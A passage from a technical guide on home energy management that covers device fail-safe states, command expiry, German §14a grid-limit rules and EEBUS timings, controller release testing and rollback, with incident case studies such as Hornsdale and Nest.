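| Heat pump | Commands only | Heating curve, with frost protection and the hot-water hygiene programme on |
| Heat pump | Commands and outdoor sensor | A fixed water temperature high enough for a cold day |
| Wallbox | Commands, but the rest of the house has a known maximum | 6 A, if that fits under the grid limit |
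| Wallbox | Commands, and the house load is unknown | Stop |

The combined load in these states has to stay within the connection's limit, because a failed energy manager sends all the devices into them at once. A heat pump at 3 kW, a cooker at 4 kW and a car at 1.4 kW draw 8.4 kW, which is just within the working limit calculated for Brussels. If the heat pump's 6 kW backup heater also comes on, the total is 14.4 kW. The installer must then either lock out the heater or set the wallbox to stop charging when it loses commands. The battery might cover the difference, but it might be empty.

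### How long a command should last

Command expiry is a time limit after which a command lapses unless the sender renews it. It limits the damage without anyone having to detect a fault:

unintended energy ≤ power × expiry

If a 5 kW charging command expires after 180 seconds, the battery can draw at most 5 × 180 ÷ 3,600 = 0.25 kWh after the controller fails. At the Belgian import price of 21 cents per kWh, that costs about five cents. If the command never expires, an empty 13.5 kWh battery charges for almost three hours until it is full, drawing about 14 kWh from the grid at a cost of about €3.

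The effect on the peak charge is larger. Drawing 5 kW for three minutes raises a quarter-hour average by 1 kW, which can add €3.50 to the month's bill. Drawing it for the full quarter-hour can add €17.50.

If the expiry is too short, ordinary message losses set off the fail-safe state. A controller that renews its command every 50 seconds sends 1,728 messages a day. If the connection loses 1% of them at random, a command with a 60-second expiry lapses about 17 times a day, because a single lost message is enough. With a 180-second expiry, three messages in a row have to be lost, which happens about once in 19 months. Real losses come in bursts, for example while a router restarts, so commands will lapse more often than that, but the longer expiry still helps a great deal.

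Each unnecessary lapse in commands does some harm. If a wallbox's fail-safe is to stop charging, 17 lapses a day exceed its contactor's daily limit of 13 starts. A heat pump may miss part of a cheap electricity period with each lapse.

The right expiry time therefore differs between devices. Three minutes suits a battery. A heat pump can keep a lowered setpoint for an hour, because even with no heating, a house with a time constant of 50 hours cools by only 0.4 °C in that time when it is freezing outside.

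A program that relays commands can easily defeat their expiry by accident. Suppose the cloud optimiser crashes and the energy manager keeps sending the optimiser's last command to the inverter as a fresh command every 50 seconds. The inverter then never enters its fail-safe state. The component that makes the decision must therefore set the time limit, and every program further down the chain must pass it on unchanged.

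A heartbeat, a message sent at fixed intervals to show that the sender is still working, has a similar weakness. Many programs send heartbeats from a separate process, which can keep sending them for days after the part that calculates setpoints has frozen. It is better to send the heartbeat when each calculation finishes.

Delayed messages can also make a device follow an outdated command. If a device reconnects after several hours, receives a command stored by the MQTT broker and starts counting the 180 seconds on arrival, it will treat the old command as new. Each command should include its creation time, and the device or energy manager should reject it once it is too old. This requires reasonably accurate clocks at both ends.

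Some interfaces have no expiry, so the device keeps the last value until it receives another. The energy manager can enforce a time limit on the cloud's commands, but its own commands to the device then have no limit. The installer can add a small independent timer that resets the device when the energy manager stops sending commands. Alternatively, the energy manager can send only commands that are harmless if they stay in force for hours, such as a cap on charging power instead of a fixed 5 kW. Frequently renewed commands must go to registers meant for temporary setpoints.

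### EEBUS and the German grid operator's limit

Germany has made these ideas a requirement for new equipment. Under section 14a of its Energy Industry Act, a grid operator may temporarily reduce the power that certain devices draw when the local grid is overloaded. The national energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, sets out the details in its ruling *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen und steuerbaren Netzanschlüssen* (2023). The ruling covers private car chargers, heat pumps, air conditioning and batteries with a connected power above 4.2 kW that went into operation after 2023, with some exceptions.

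The grid operator's command reaches the house through a control box next to the meter. The box passes it either to a single device or to the energy manager, through relays or a digital link. VDE FNN, the grid-technology forum of the German engineering association VDE, strongly recommends the digital link. Its *Requirements for the technical design of the physical and logical interfaces* (2026) describes two protocols for the link, EEBUS and KNX.

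The timings below come from the EEBus Initiative's *EEBus High-Level Test Specification Limitation of Power Production* (2024), which covers limits on what a home feeds into the grid. According to VDE FNN, limits on consumption use the same sequence of heartbeat and fail-safe values. The timings are probably the same too, but a builder should confirm them in the consumption specification.

1. In normal operation, the control box and the energy manager each send a heartbeat at least every 60 seconds. While the connection works, the box also sends a fail-safe limit and a minimum duration for later use.
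2. When the grid is overloaded, the box sends a power limit, which may carry its own duration. The energy manager accepts or rejects the limit and replies accordingly. It lifts the limit when the duration ends or the box deactivates it.
3. If no heartbeat arrives for 120 seconds, the energy manager applies the fail-safe limit. If the box never sent one, it uses the value configured beforehand.
4. It keeps this limit for at least the minimum duration, which must be between 2 and 24 hours, unless contact returns first or another rule permits an earlier end.
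5. Once communication is possible again, the box must send a heartbeat and a current limit within 60 seconds. An active limit that the energy manager can apply replaces the fail-safe limit, and a deactivated one ends the restriction.
6. If the heartbeat returns but no limit follows within 120 seconds, the energy manager may run without a limit. It may also do so if the minimum duration ends and contact has not returned.

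The third step applies even when no limit was in force, so a loose network cable on a quiet summer afternoon will restrict the house for two hours or more if nobody reconnects it. This is a drawback, but the step ensures that neither a fault nor a resident who unplugs the cable can switch off the grid's protection.

The EEBUS fail-safe limit only caps power to protect the grid. It doesn't heat the house or preserve the battery's reserve, so each device still needs its own sensible fail-safe state within that limit.

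The heartbeat also covers only the last few metres of the connection. VDE FNN explains that a control box can store several commands and carry them out without contact with the grid operator. A steady heartbeat shows that the box is working, but the grid operator may have lost contact with it hours ago.

If a device in the fail-safe state receives a heartbeat followed by a limit it can't apply, it rejects the limit and the protocol moves it to normal operation without one. The EEBus Initiative therefore advises the sender to respond to the rejection, for example by trying again later or choosing another value. A sender that only logs the rejection would leave the device unrestricted during the overload.

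VDE FNN releases the household from the limit when the minimum duration ends, but if the fault is on the household's side, the owner must repair it immediately or keep the equipment permanently at its minimum power. An energy manager can rarely tell a failed control box from a failed cable on the household's side, so it should alert the owner within minutes, long before the limit ends.

Products handle these states differently. KOSTAL's *Smart Grid power limitation* describes an energy meter that displays the time since the last heartbeat and the limit it will use if the connection fails. These two values let an installer tell a real grid limit from a broken connection. SMA's home energy manager applies the fail-safe limit as soon as its link to the control box breaks, according to SMA's *Festlegungsverfahren zur Integration von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen*. Bender, which makes charge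 controllers, lets the installer set the wallbox's fail-safe power and the minimum time it applies. Setting the power to zero would stop the car from charging for hours whenever the connection to the energy manager failed.

### The older relay connection

Many devices still receive the grid operator's signal through a relay. In VDE FNN's standard wiring, activating one relay limits all the consuming devices connected to it, and deactivating it lifts the limit. The relay can't transmit a heartbeat, a duration or a reply. If a closed contact signals a limit, a broken wire leaves the circuit open, as in normal operation, and the device runs at full power.

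An installer can make a broken wire restrict charging instead of releasing it. WARP Charger's *§14a EnWG* describes a setting that determines whether a closed or an open input activates the limit. With the open setting and matching wiring, a broken wire activates the limit. The restriction then lasts until someone notices the fault, because a relay has no minimum duration after which the limit could end.

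### The 4.2 kW minimum

The grid operator must leave each directly controlled device at least 4.2 kW, or 40% of its connected power for heat pumps and air conditioning above 11 kW. If an energy manager controls several devices together, they share an allowance. Without such large units it is

4.2 kW + (number of devices − 1) × factor × 4.2 kW

The factor is 0.8 for two devices, 0.75 for three and lower for more, because the devices rarely all run at full power together. Two devices get 7.56 kW and three get 10.5 kW.

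The energy manager may divide this allowance as it likes. If the heat pump draws 3 kW and the battery is idle, 7.5 kW remain for the car. A three-phase wallbox can then charge at 10 A per phase, or 6.9 kW. Direct control could have limited it to 4.2 kW. Solar power that the devices use directly doesn't count towards the allowance. The house's own grid limit still applies.

A limit of 4.2 kW only just allows three-phase charging. The minimum current of 6 A per phase draws 4.14 kW at 230 V. Above 233 V, the same current draws more than 4.2 kW, and an energy manager that strictly enforces the limit on measured power would stop the charging. This should be uncommon during a real grid limit, because overload from heavy consumption usually lowers the voltage. It is more likely in a test at noon, when the neighbourhood's solar panels push the voltage up.

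Some cars and wallboxes can't charge that slowly. If the minimum is 8 A on three phases, the lowest power is 5.5 kW. The Bundesnetzagentur requires a device that can't run at the limit to drop to the next lower level it supports. A wallbox that can switch to one phase may continue at 16 A, or 3.7 kW, but any other has to stop.

A car can stop charging for longer than the power limit lasts. In *§14a EnWG compliance for HEMS systems*, Kraft describes software from the German company gridX that stops charging while the limit is below the wallbox's minimum and uses a safety lock to keep the car from resuming for eight minutes. The lock protects the contactor and the car from rapid switching. But if the heat pump keeps starting and stopping, and the energy manager repeatedly gives the wallbox slightly too little power as a result, the car could spend much of the evening waiting.

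Heat pumps can fare worse, because a power limit can stop them completely. The Bundesnetzagentur (2023) announced that operators would not be able to switch devices off completely and that a heat pump could still run under the limit. But Kraft writes that for heat pumps with SG Ready, a simple interface with four operating modes, gridX translates the limit into the mode that stops the heat pump. A 3 kW compressor could run under the 4.2 kW limit, but the 6 kW backup heater exceeds it, and the interface can't block the heater alone.

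The same translation would be more serious after a lost connection if the energy manager also applied it to the fail-safe limit. At −10 °C outside, the leaky house with a time constant of 20 hours would cool from 20 to 17.1 °C in two hours, the shortest minimum duration EEBUS permits. A heat pump that accepts a power limit directly avoids this problem. With an SG Ready heat pump, the installer should ask whether the energy manager can leave the compressor running and lock out the backup heater in another way.

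Batteries are simpler. KOSTAL's *Power limitation in accordance with Section14a* describes an inverter that caps the battery's charging from the grid at a set level, currently no more than 4,200 W, while the limit is active.

A full battery could help the household through a limit by supplying the car or the heat pump, but not all products use it this way. The open-source charging software evcc pauses grid charging and stops the battery from discharging, according to evcc's *External Limit (§14a, §9)*. gridX doesn't use the battery to compensate either, which Kraft attributes to technical constraints in the interface between the battery and the energy manager. This approach is cautious, because if a battery supplying the house stopped unexpectedly, as several did in Brussels, the house would break the limit at once.

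Ending a limit can cause the next overload. Kraft notes that a car with a charging target may then charge faster than usual to catch up. If every car in the street does this, demand jumps just as the grid has recovered. The Bundesnetzagentur therefore requires a stepwise return to normal. An energy manager can help by raising power slowly and applying its random start delay here too.

### Who has priority

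Grid operator, owner and controller often want different things from the same device. Most of these conflicts disappear if the software treats each request as either an upper limit or a wish. All upper limits apply together, so the lowest one counts:

permitted power = min(cable limit, room left under the grid limit, grid operator's limit, owner's limit)

The controller keeps power at or below the lowest limit that applies. If the cable allows 11 kW, the house has 6 kW to spare, the grid operator permits 4.2 kW and the owner has set no limit, the car gets at most 4.2 kW, whatever the electricity price. The German ruling likewise gives the grid operator's reduction precedence over market-based control when the two conflict or the operator requires a larger reduction. The control box carries out commands from other authorised companies, such as those that trade the flexibility of home devices,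 only when no grid operator command is active.

The owner can't override a grid limit by choosing a faster charging mode. In evcc, the limit applies to every mode. The limit also takes priority over a deadline such as "car full by seven", so if the car will miss the deadline, the energy manager should tell the driver early enough to make other plans.

Minimum temperatures need more care, because the danger is too little power. The heat pump should get its share of the allowance before the car and the battery. The battery reserve doesn't conflict with a section 14a limit, since the limit restricts what devices draw from the grid and never requires a battery to discharge. A virtual power plant's request to export is commercial and must not drain the battery below the reserve the owner has set.

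When the owner's instruction conflicts with the controller's, the device should follow the owner's, within the safety limits. The owner's instruction should also have an expiry. "Charge at full power now", for example, should lapse when the car leaves, so that a request made in a hurry one evening doesn't keep the controller out of use for months.

Priorities written in a document have no effect if two programs can write to the same device, because most devices follow the latest command. For example, a safety routine sets the wallbox to zero at 18:00. One second later, a charging routine that began its calculation before the stop writes 16 A. The car resumes charging, even though both programs worked as intended and the log contains a correct stop command.

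Only one program should write to each device, so that programs don't overwrite each other's commands. The others send it their limits and requests, which it combines just before each write. A stop must also stay in force until its sender lifts it or it expires, because the next write would overwrite a one-off command to write zero.

### After a restart

A device usually loses its previous state when it restarts. EEBUS takes the cautious approach of starting the device at its fail-safe limit, where it waits for a heartbeat and a current limit. If neither arrives within 120 seconds, it may run freely.

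A device that loses contact while running must normally keep the fail-safe limit for at least two hours, but if it restarts during that time, the protocol allows it to drop the limit after two minutes. VDE FNN expects the system to respect the limit for the whole specified duration. A careful builder would therefore make the device store when the fail-safe state began and finish the remaining wait after a restart.

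A device can also lose a changed fail-safe limit when it restarts, because the EEBus Initiative recommends but does not require that devices keep it. The device then returns to the previously configured limit, so the control box should send its values again after every reconnection.

The WARP wallbox and energy manager can also receive the grid operator's signal from other software through a programming interface. According to WARP Charger, a state set this way returns to inactive after a reboot. If the software sends the limit once at 18:00 and the wallbox restarts at 18:10, charging continues without a limit. The sender therefore has to repeat the limit regularly or check for restarts.

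When the energy manager starts, it should get a fresh meter reading, the actual state of each device, the month's peak and the time of the last compressor start before it sends any command. Until it has them, the devices can stay in their fail-safe states. If it crashes and restarts every few minutes, it should stop taking back control, since each attempt may start the compressor or switch the wallbox again.

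### Old measurements that look new

Commands can also arrive on time but be based on outdated data. Suppose the grid meter's reading freezes at 2 kW before the car starts charging. With a working limit of 8.4 kW, the energy manager gives the car 6.4 kW. Someone then turns on a 4 kW cooker, and the house draws 12.4 kW while the software still uses the 2 kW reading.

Every measurement needs a timestamp and a maximum age. The maximum might be ten seconds for the grid meter and 15 minutes for a room thermometer. A car's state of charge from the manufacturer's cloud may still be useful after an hour if the car has not been charging. When a measurement exceeds its maximum age, the software must treat it as missing.

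A timestamp doesn't expose every stale reading, because some gateways attach the current time to an old one. A house's consumption constantly changes by at least a few watts, so a grid reading that stays exactly the same for a minute probably comes from a frozen sensor. The wallbox should then go to its fail-safe state for an unknown house load, even though commands are still arriving.

### Reading back the measured power

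A command may have no effect even after the device accepts it. After each command, the energy manager can check whether the device confirmed it, whether the device has stored the right setpoint, and whether the measured power has changed. Only the power measurement shows what the equipment is doing. VDE FNN supports all three checks by requiring the device to confirm that it has accepted and physically carried out the limit in time, and to make its present limits and power available for reading.

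The check has to wait for the device to respond, which took up to 40 seconds for one Brussels battery and can take several minutes for a heat pump. It also has to distinguish a car drawing more than its limit, which is a fault, from one drawing less, which is normal because the car may be nearly full.

If the car is still drawing 7.4 kW 30 seconds after the wallbox was told to stop, the energy manager can repeat the command once. Sending it every second would only fill the log. If the second command also fails, the energy manager should count the 7.4 kW as a load it can't control, reduce the other devices to stay under the grid limit, and alert the owner.

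A test certificate can't replace this measurement. The EEBus Initiative's specification doesn't require test engineers to measure whether a device actually keeps to its limit, although they may. According to the specification, passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that two products will work together.

The log should record the result as well as the command. evcc records when each limit began and ended, its value, and the grid power at the start. That power reading doesn't show whether the house drew less afterwards. A second reading a minute later would show that, and regular readings until the limit ended would show whether the reduction lasted. The Bundesnetzagentur requires owners to be able to show that their equipment carried out a reduction, and to keep the evidence for two years.

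### Handing over to simpler control

Most faults don't require every device to enter its fail-safe state immediately. If the cloud optimiser fails at eight in the evening, the schedule it sent that afternoon may still be good for the night, and the energy manager can keep following it while the safety layer checks each command. When the schedule ends or the house deviates too far from it, the fallback policy takes over, for example self-consumption for the battery and a fixed charging time for the car. The devices need their own fail-safe states only if the energy manager fails as well.

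The handover should start automatically when a measurable condition is met, such as a missed calculation, an expired price list, several rejected schedules in a row or a device that doesn't follow its commands. A language-model agent asked whether it is still working properly may well give a confident but wrong answer.

The fallback policy must start from the present state of the house. If the battery is charging at 5 kW and the fallback requires it to discharge at 2 kW, a ramp limit of 1 kW a minute spreads the 7 kW change over seven minutes. A compressor that started five minutes ago must finish its minimum running time. The fallback also needs the month's peak and the car's departure time, so the energy manager has to store both outside the controller in case it fails.

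Returning control needs a higher threshold than taking it away. Otherwise, a controller with an unstable connection might gain and lose control of the house every few minutes, and the setpoint would change each time. The energy manager could require 15 minutes of valid commands before it hands control back, and after the third handover in a day it could wait for a person to investigate the cause. The household loses little in the meantime, as in Brussels, where the plain rules cost no more than the optimiser.

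## Testing, releasing, watching and rolling back a controller

A fallback policy takes over when a controller stops working, but it does little against a new version that runs normally and sends worse commands than the old one. The operator therefore has to test each new version where mistakes do little harm, release it to a few homes at a time, and be able to restore the old one.

Any change that can alter a command creates a new version of the controller, whether it is new code, a retrained model, a reworded prompt or a corrected tariff table. Device makers also change the firmware on their devices. Qvantum's *How Firmware and Software Updates Work* explains that the company automatically sends its heat pumps new firmware, including the core logic for heating and hot water. A controller that passed its tests in October may be working with different firmware in November, so the operator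 should log each device's firmware version and repeat the hardware tests when it changes.

### Six steps from recorded data to the whole fleet

The figures in this table are examples for a company serving tens of thousands of homes. An operator should write down the figures it will use before the tests begin, because it is easy to explain away a bad result afterwards.

| Step | What the operator does | Pass condition |
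|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the new version on a year of recorded prices, forecasts and measurements | A valid command for every interval, and an explanation for every large difference from the old version |
| Simulation with injected faults | Breaks one input, message or device at a time in a simulated house | Every binding limit holds, and the planned fallback starts in time |
| Test bench | Sends commands to each supported inverter, heat pump and wallbox | Measured power follows each command, and each device enters its fail-safe state when commands stop |
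| Shadow mode | Runs the new version on live data in 100 homes for two weeks without carrying out its commands | No missed calculations, and no more safety-layer corrections than for the old version |
| A few homes | Controls ten volunteers' homes for two weeks within narrow limits | No limit violations and no missed car departures |
| Growing groups | Extends the release to 1%, 10%, 50% and then all homes | No rollback trigger, and at least two weeks in each group |

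Replay takes little effort, so it should include the days most likely to break the software, such as the 23-hour and 25-hour days, the first day of quarter-hourly prices, and the days with abnormal prices in Finland and Germany. But the recorded temperatures and battery levels depend on the old version's commands. If the old version filled the battery at two in the morning, the recording shows a full battery at four, even if the new version would have waited until four to charge it. Replay can therefore check individual decisions, but estimating a whole day's cost requires a simulation that updates the state of the house after each command.

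*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a shorter sequence. The researchers first compared learning agents in a simulation of a generic building. They then built a digital twin (a simulation matched to one real building), trained an agent in it, and monitored that agent in the occupied home. A company whose controller must work with dozens of device models needs more steps between simulation and use in occupied homes.

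Good results in simulation do not replace those steps. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reviews an agent that, in simulation, controlled temperature as well as an ideal predictive controller but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over two months of cooling, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. Because the simulation used a different baseline, its result gave little idea of how the agent would compare with the rules it was meant to replace. The review also cites Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of the studies they examined had applied reinforcement learning in real buildings.

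### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how the system responds. Past incidents are a good source of faults to inject. Amber, an Australian electricity supplier, controls customers' batteries with software called SmartShift. Several of the examples in this table come from *SmartShift Status*, Amber's public log of the software's failures.

| Fault to inject | What happened in practice | What the test should require |
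|---|---|---|
| Prices stop arriving | SmartShift failed for about two and a half hours in March 2026, and the batteries stayed in self-consumption | The same harmless result, plus an alarm |
| The command that ends a restriction gets lost | Enphase solar systems stayed throttled in December 2025, some producing nothing | The restriction expires by itself |
| A device accepts a command and ignores it | Some Sungrow inverters kept exporting in autumn 2025 while SmartShift recorded a reduction | An alarm based on measured power |
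| The battery level suddenly reads almost zero | Sigenergy batteries did this for 16 hours in August 2025 | The controller rejects the impossible change |
| A database marks active customers as closed | Amber's software automatically removed their devices in April 2026 | A person confirms mass removals |

The Enphase repair was a simple form of command expiry: any leftover restriction now ends at midnight.

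A controller's recovery from a power cut needs testing on real hardware, in every operating mode. FacilitiesNet reports a recall of about 56,000 Daikin, Amana and Goodman heat pumps that could restart in heating mode after a power interruption while the thermostat was calling for cooling. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Daikin Comfort Technologies Manufacturing Recalls Daikin FIT* lists no injuries. An engineer could find this fault by cutting the power during cooling and measuring the temperature of the air from the system after it restarts.

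Some faults appear only when two settings are on together. Schulz (2026) reports in *Recall urged for Daikin air conditioning system* that Daikin paid a New Zealand customer $23,000 after he claimed that its system had heated his children's bedrooms to intolerable levels. Daikin told Consumer NZ that the bug occurs only when comfort mode and the vertical airflow setting are both on, a combination it called rarely used. It has since produced a patch that lowers the maximum temperature when both are on.

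Twenty on/off settings have more than a million combinations, too many to test on hardware. But eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two settings, which is enough to trigger a bug like Daikin's. They may still miss faults that need a particular combination of three settings.

### What shadow mode can't show

In shadow mode, the new controller runs on live data, and the operator records its commands without carrying them out. This is a good way to test data feeds and calculation times, and to count the commands the safety layer would reject. The new controller needs an account that can't write to any device. Otherwise, one wrong setting could put two controllers in charge of the same battery.

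Shadow mode can't show how the equipment would respond to the new controller, because the equipment is still following the old one. If the new version proposes a lower water temperature at six in the evening, the operator doesn't learn whether the compressor would have stopped, how far the rooms would have cooled, or whether the backup heater would have switched on later. At seven, the new version receives the temperature of a house that the old version kept warm, so it bases its next command on that temperature instead of the one its own earlier command would have produced. The operator can simulate the missing response, but errors in the simulation then affect the test results.

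According to Tibber's *Huawei* (2025), some Huawei batteries controlled by Tibber, a Norwegian electricity supplier, went into sleep mode and did not wake up when instructed. Shadow mode could not have revealed this fault because it sends no real commands. The controller would have scheduled these batteries sensibly every night, and the operator would have counted savings from energy that the batteries could not have released. Tibber began investigating in November 2025, but Huawei did not release corrective firmware until January 2026. Installers had to roll it out, so Tibber couldn't repair the fault by changing its own software.

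### The first homes and the growing groups

In the first homes, the operator should test how the equipment responds while limiting the commands the controller can send. The operator might cap the battery at 2 kW instead of 5 kW, raise its reserve to 50%, and prevent the controller from letting any room fall more than half a degree below the usual setpoint. Volunteers need a button that returns the house to the plain rule and a phone number to call for help.

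Testing a controller in ten homes is enough to find a fault that affects most installations, but too few to reliably find a rare one. If a fault occurs in 3% of devices, the probability that at least one of the ten homes has it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. It takes 99 homes to reach 95%. The homes must also have the right equipment, because a fault in Fronius inverters won't appear in 99 homes that have Tesla batteries instead.

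Other faults appear only as the fleet grows. In November 2025, SmartShift's database couldn't keep up after an increase in enrolled devices, and commands failed at random. In January 2026, about 5,500 Sigenergy batteries had control failures for most of a day because of how the maker's servers limited the rate of requests. A test in ten homes would not have found either problem. An operator can simulate the expected number of requests beforehand, but it needs permission to do this on another company's servers, which is a good reason to expand in stages.

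### How many homes a cost test needs

An extra cost of €0.10 a day is hard to notice in one home, but across 100,000 homes it comes to €10,000 a day. To detect it, the operator can subtract each home's counterfactual bill from its actual bill every day. The number of these paired differences it needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ extra cost)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning the test gives a false alarm in 5% of cases when the true difference is zero. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the test detects a difference of the chosen size in 80% of cases. If the differences have a standard deviation of €1, the result is 2.8² × 10² = 784 home-days, or 112 homes for a week.

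This number is too low because it treats the home-days as independent, when homes in the same region share weather and prices. Pairing removes the effect of a cold day that raises both bills equally, but a new version that handles sunny days badly will lose money in most homes on the same sunny day. A week with one sunny day therefore provides only one test of that weakness, however many homes take part.

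If the differences in any two homes on the same day have a correlation of ρ, the required number of home-days grows by a factor of

1 + (homes − 1) × ρ

With 112 homes and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 6.55. The test then needs about 5,140 home-days, so the 112 homes have to take part for 46 days instead of seven. Adding homes barely shortens the test, since even an unlimited number would need 40 days. The test actually has to run longer than 46 days, because sunny days tend to follow sunny days and a spring test doesn't show how the controller performs in January.

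Rare, expensive mistakes also increase the number of independent home-days a test needs. If the new version causes a €17.50 peak charge on one home-day in 100, the standard deviation rises from €1 to about €2, and the test needs four times as many home-days. Checking the result early raises the risk of a false alarm. An operator that tests at 5% significance after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first alarm, will get a false alarm in about 14% of harmless releases. It should either test once on a planned date or use a stricter threshold for each check.

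A cost test of this size proves little about safety. If a harmful event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is about 3 ÷ n. After 784 home-days without a blown fuse, that bound is 0.38% per home-day, or 1.4 blown fuses per home per year. Protection against such events has to come from the safety layer and the bench tests.

### What to watch, and when to go back

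Rollback means returning the software, model and settings to an earlier version known to work. It should start automatically when certain measurements cross a threshold, because a release may go wrong in the middle of the night. Depending on the problem, the rollback may cover one home or every home with the new version. The initial thresholds may need adjusting.

| Measurement | Roll back one home | Roll back the whole group |
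|---|---|---|
| Safety-layer interventions | The layer changes over 20% of a day's commands | Twice the rate of homes on the old version |
| Limit violations | One confirmed overload longer than a minute | Two homes with the same cause |
| Compressor starts | Twice the home's usual number at that outdoor temperature | 25% more than homes on the old version |
| Indoor temperature | Below the minimum for 30 minutes | More such homes than chance would explain |
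| Unmet car departures | One, if the car was plugged in long enough | More than chance would explain |
| Cost against the plain rule | €2 extra in a day | The planned cost test finds a loss |

"More than chance would explain" has to be defined as a numerical threshold. If drivers in a group of 1,000 homes normally find five cars a day without enough charge, and the cases are independent, chance alone produces 13 or more on about one day in 500. A threshold of 13 would therefore cause a false alarm less than once a year.

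A power cut or a server failure can also push the count past 13. On the evening of 27 October 2026, Amber detected communication failures with 1KOMMA5°, FoxESS and GoodWe devices at the same time. Some comparable homes should therefore stay on the old version throughout the release. If they fail too, the update is probably not the cause, and a rollback won't help.

The comparison has to be separate for each device model and firmware version. If 3% of solar inverters stop producing, the fleet's total output falls by about 3%, which a passing cloud could also cause, but the zero readings are obvious in the data for the affected model alone.

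Homes that stop reporting need the most attention, since a device that has shut down can't report a cold room. The operator should treat missing data as a possible failure and investigate any increase in it after an update. Outsiders often notice a failure before the operator does. Pingoru's *API Disruption* (2026) reproduces an incident report from the car charger maker Zaptec, whose interface for other companies' software began to fail at 00:23 on 14 February 2026. Zaptec learned of the failure from a partner 55 minutes later. Cars continued to charge because the core charging system was separate.

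### Restoring everything that changed

Restoring only the code can make matters worse. Suppose the old version stores a battery's charge as a percentage and the new one stores it as a fraction. If the operator restores only the code, the old version reads a stored 0.4 as 0.4% instead of 40% and charges the battery from the grid at any price. Each release should therefore have one number that identifies a matching set of code, trained model, prompt, tariff data and device settings, and the operator should restore the whole set.

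Device settings are the easiest part of a rollback to forget, because they are stored in the house. If a new version lowers the battery reserve to 10%, the reserve stays at 10% after a rollback unless the old software happens to write that setting. Amber's log describes FoxESS devices that stayed in virtual power plant mode after their owners had left SmartShift, which blocked the owners' own scheduling. An operator should save every setting before a release and read it back after a rollback. It should restore only the values the release changed, so that it doesn't overwrite a reserve that a resident has since raised.

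After a rollback, the old code also needs current tariff data in a format it can read. If a levy changed on 1 August and the operator goes back to a version from July, that version needs the August levy in the format it used in July. Otherwise, the rollback fixes the software fault but leaves the controller using the wrong price.

A rollback must never restore earlier values of the month's peak, the time of the last compressor start or the day's count of contactor starts, because these records describe what has happened to the house, whichever version caused it. If a faulty release raised the month's peak, restoring the old value would needlessly limit car charging, just as losing the figure in a restart would.

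| After a rollback | Can the operator restore it? |
|---|---|
| Code, model, prompt, tariff table | Yes, if the old copies still exist and work |
| Device settings | Yes, if the operator saved them and the device is online |
| Device firmware | Sometimes; many devices refuse older versions |
| Recorded monthly peak | No; 5 kW extra costs €17.50 in the Belgian example |
| Energy sold too cheaply | No; buying back 10 kWh costs €1.39 more than the sale earned |
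| A cold night or a missed journey | No |
| Battery cycles, compressor starts, memory rewrites | No |

The operator can refund the money, but nothing can reverse the harms in the last two rows. Limits have to prevent them, because even an instant rollback begins after the harm has started.

A rollback is a release to thousands of homes and can fail in the same ways as any other release. The operator should practise it on the test bench and in the first few homes before releasing to more homes, and measure how long it takes. The random start delay must also apply when homes switch back. The operator should not roll back to versions with known security holes. Homes that are offline will miss the rollback, so the operator needs a list of them and another way to reach the residents. In the Daikin recall, owners of units without WiFi had to register for instructions and install the update themselves.

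### When the provider changes the language model

An agent built on another company's language model can change even if the operator releases no update. Providers commonly offer a model under both a general name, which they may later point to a newer model, and a dated name, which refers to the same model until they retire it. The operator of a home-energy agent should use the dated name, log the model name returned with each answer, and switch to the fallback policy if an unexpected name appears.

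The operator should treat a newer model as a new controller, even if it scores better on general benchmarks. A prompt tuned to the old model may worsen the new one's performance. In the tests by Jonah and colleagues, the guided prompt helped Qwen-3 but harmed Llama-3.3. The operator has to repeat the release sequence with the model and prompt together, starting with requests that conflict with a limit.

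A short test can miss an occasional failure. Jonah and colleagues used 39 runs for each model and prompt. If a new model breaks the power cap in 5% of runs, there is a 14% chance that 39 runs will show no violation. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Running a fixed set of test requests every day also helps detect changes the provider hasn't announced.

Once a provider retires a model, the operator can't roll back to it. The operator should test a replacement while the old model is still available and run the two side by side. If no replacement passes in time, the household can keep its conventional optimiser or simple rule and lose only the ability to make requests in ordinary language. An open model on the operator's own hardware avoids forced retirement, but the operator then has to maintain it.

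### Hornsdale: a setting nobody checked

The Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia is far larger than a home battery, but a court has documented its failure in unusual detail. In 2019, the grid operator AEMO paid for the 100 MW battery to stand ready to stabilise the grid's frequency after a power station or line failed. *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (Federal Court of Australia, 2022) records that Tesla's firmware update on 23 July 2019 changed a setting called droop from 1.7% to 3.7%.

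Droop determines how strongly the battery responds to a change in frequency. The normal frequency is 50 Hz, and the battery responds to deviations of more than 0.15 Hz. This formula reproduces the court's figures:

power = 100 MW × (deviation − 0.15 Hz) ÷ (50 Hz × droop)

At 49.5 Hz, the deviation is 0.5 Hz. With a droop of 1.7%, the battery delivers 41 MW, and with 3.7% it delivers 19 MW, or 46% of what its owner had promised.

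The battery looked normal as long as the frequency stayed close to 50 Hz. On 9 October, a power station in Queensland failed and the battery delivered too little power. The owner was supposed to analyse the battery's response after such events under its compliance programme, but it learned of the shortfall only when AEMO reported it on 12 November. Tesla corrected the setting two days later, 114 days after the update. The court imposed a penalty of A$900,000. The owner had already repaid A$3.4 million of the A$6.4 million it had received for the service in that period.

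The test bench step would have caught this. An engineer could have fed the updated controller a simulated frequency of 49.5 Hz and compared its response with 41 MW. Comparing all settings before and after the update would have been even simpler. Shadow mode would probably have missed it, because the frequency rarely moves far enough. The owner has since added checks after firmware updates, and now tests the response to ordinary frequency deviations at least once a week.

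### Nest: a fault that took two weeks to appear

In December 2015, the thermostat maker Nest sent out firmware version 5.1.3. According to The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016), the update left thermostats unresponsive and often drained their batteries, so they couldn't control the heating. Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers said the bug "didn't show up for about two weeks".

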